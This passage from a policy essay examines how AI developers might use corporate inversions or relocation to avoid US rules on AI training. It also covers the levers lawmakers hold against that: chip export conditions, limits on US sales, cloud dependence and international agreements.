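A firm can also try to become foreign on paper while its chips and staff stay where they are. Tax lawyers call this an inversion. The American company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent, and its shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the parent.

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American companies such as Ingersoll-Rand moved their legal seats to Bermuda to cut taxes. Congress responded in 2004 with a test based on ownership. If the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the foreign parent, the United States continues to tax it as an American company. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, the parent counts as foreign but loses some of the tax benefits. A company is exempt from both rules if it has substantial business in the new home country, which now means about a quarter of its staff, assets and income.

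The law ended most simple moves to Bermuda, but companies began merging with foreign companies large enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80 percent. Burger King became part of a Canadian group in 2014, and the medical device maker Medtronic moved its legal seat to Ireland in 2015 but kept its main offices in Minnesota. The Treasury tightened the rules in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Two days after the 2016 changes, Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have made it an Irish company.

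Inversions have been rare since then. Stricter rules clearly stopped some deals, but Congress also cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017, which left companies with less to gain from inverting.

A large AI developer would have trouble finding a big enough partner. One worth $1 trillion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $250 billion to bring its shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80 percent, or more than $667 billion to bring it below 60 percent. American shareholders would usually owe capital gains tax on the exchange if the new parent company counted as foreign and they owned more than half of it. Founders and early employees would owe the most because their shares have gained the most.

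But the inversion rules only remove the tax advantage and do not forbid the move. If a developer merged with a small Singapore company, the tax code would treat the new parent as American, so the developer would still pay American taxes and its shareholders would generally owe nothing on the exchange of shares. The developer might accept that to avoid a separation order that covered only companies incorporated in the United States. Congress could close that gap by borrowing the 80 percent test from tax law.

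The inversion rules also don't cover a company founded abroad, because no American company has inverted. Researchers can leave an American developer and incorporate in Paris, as Mistral's founders did.

### What a departed firm would still have to obey

If a developer managed to leave the United States, it would escape rules on training there and government inspectors in its offices, but not rules on its American sales. Its other business ties to the country would also leave it exposed to American regulation.

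| What the firm still uses | What the US government could do |
|---|---|
| American customers | Regulate the price, terms and release of its products |
| American cloud providers | Order them to cut the firm off or hand over data |
| Chips made with American technology | Require a licence for new ones |
| American banks and investors | Block payments and investment under IEEPA |
| Federal contracts | Set conditions or exclude the firm |

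A firm that left would find American cloud computing especially hard to replace. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the firm would probably have to rent any very large foreign site from one of them. The CLOUD Act would then still let American officials obtain its data with a warrant. The firm could avoid relying on an American provider by renting from a local company, but that company would still depend on American chips.

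Federal contracts do less to keep firms in the United States because a firm can decide to do without them. Companies under foreign control can normally do classified work only if they shield it from their owners. The September ruling on Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon has considerable freedom to exclude even an American supplier on security grounds.

A firm that left would also lose some legal protection. Anthropic won its case in August partly on free-speech grounds, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The firm would be subject to its new host country's laws, and its old government might still obstruct its business, as China did when Meta tried to buy Manus.

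A developer that gave up American customers, chips, cloud providers and money would escape nearly all of the rules, but it would struggle to compete. Most firms would do better to keep their American customers and move only the regulated activity abroad. Lawmakers have several ways to make that harder.

### Tying chip exports to foreign safeguards

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop new AI data centers in the United States until strong national safeguards for safety, workers and the environment were in place. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A firm therefore could not escape the pause by shipping its chips to a country with light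 rules.

The usual objection to withholding American chips is that countries will buy Chinese ones instead. Nvidia and AMD argued this against the Diffusion Rule, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't count on American AI (ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). All three companies had sales at stake. The objection isn't very convincing for the next year or two, since Huawei has few chips to spare, but a long ban would give other countries a reason to develop their own.

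The ban would also not cover chips already abroad, which firms could rent. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but took until November 2026 to issue a rule aimed at large-scale renting.

The bill might send some construction to regulated countries. If the EU's laws met the American standard before Congress passed its own safeguards, firms could ship chips to Europe while the pause at home continued. That would be leakage, but to a place with its own rules. Congress could reduce it by making the two parts of the bill end at the same time, but European governments would object strongly to losing chips because of a delay in Congress.

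### Conditions on selling in the United States

Congress could instead bar the sale in the United States of any model whose developer had exceeded a training limit anywhere in the world. To make the limit enforceable, it could also bar models from developers that refused inspections of their foreign sites.

Models that anyone can download are the biggest problem for this approach. A developer in Beijing that publishes its model's weights can reach American users without an American sales office. Chinese models already account for about 61 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and argues that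 export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

The government could most practically enforce a rule on sales through cloud providers and large companies that run models for their own customers, because it could inspect them far more easily than it could stop individuals from downloading a file. Some customers would still use banned models in secret, and a court might strike down the rule if it decided that publishing model weights was protected speech.

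Foreign governments would also resent American inspectors. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that other economies and American AI companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A sales condition would give foreign users another reason to look for models that Washington can't influence, even though it would not cut them off.

### Agreements among countries

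If the main places that could host frontier training adopted the same limits, a firm would have little reason to move between them. Some industry leaders say they would accept shared limits. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and in February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar statement about slowing down. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government in July to build the capacity to set the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop common guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

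Each government would gain from cheating on an international agreement or staying out of it, because a country that refused to join could attract the firms that everyone else had restricted. Satellites could help verify compliance by revealing large data centers, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. An agreement with China might also take years, while developers now release new models every few months.

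A smaller agreement would be easier to reach. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make nearly all the best AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that produce them. If these countries limited supplies to any country that refused to join, a country with light rules could not easily get enough chips for a frontier data center. The United States is already prepared to pressure other countries for a similar purpose. A Senate bill would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, and the November rule allows the government to respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports. But allies that join under pressure may enforce the rules halfheartedly.

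Other governments would also have to want the same rule. They might agree to limit dangerous capabilities, because a model trained in one country can do harm in any country. They have no comparable reason to control what OpenAI charges customers in Ohio, but the United States could cap prices for American customers without their help.
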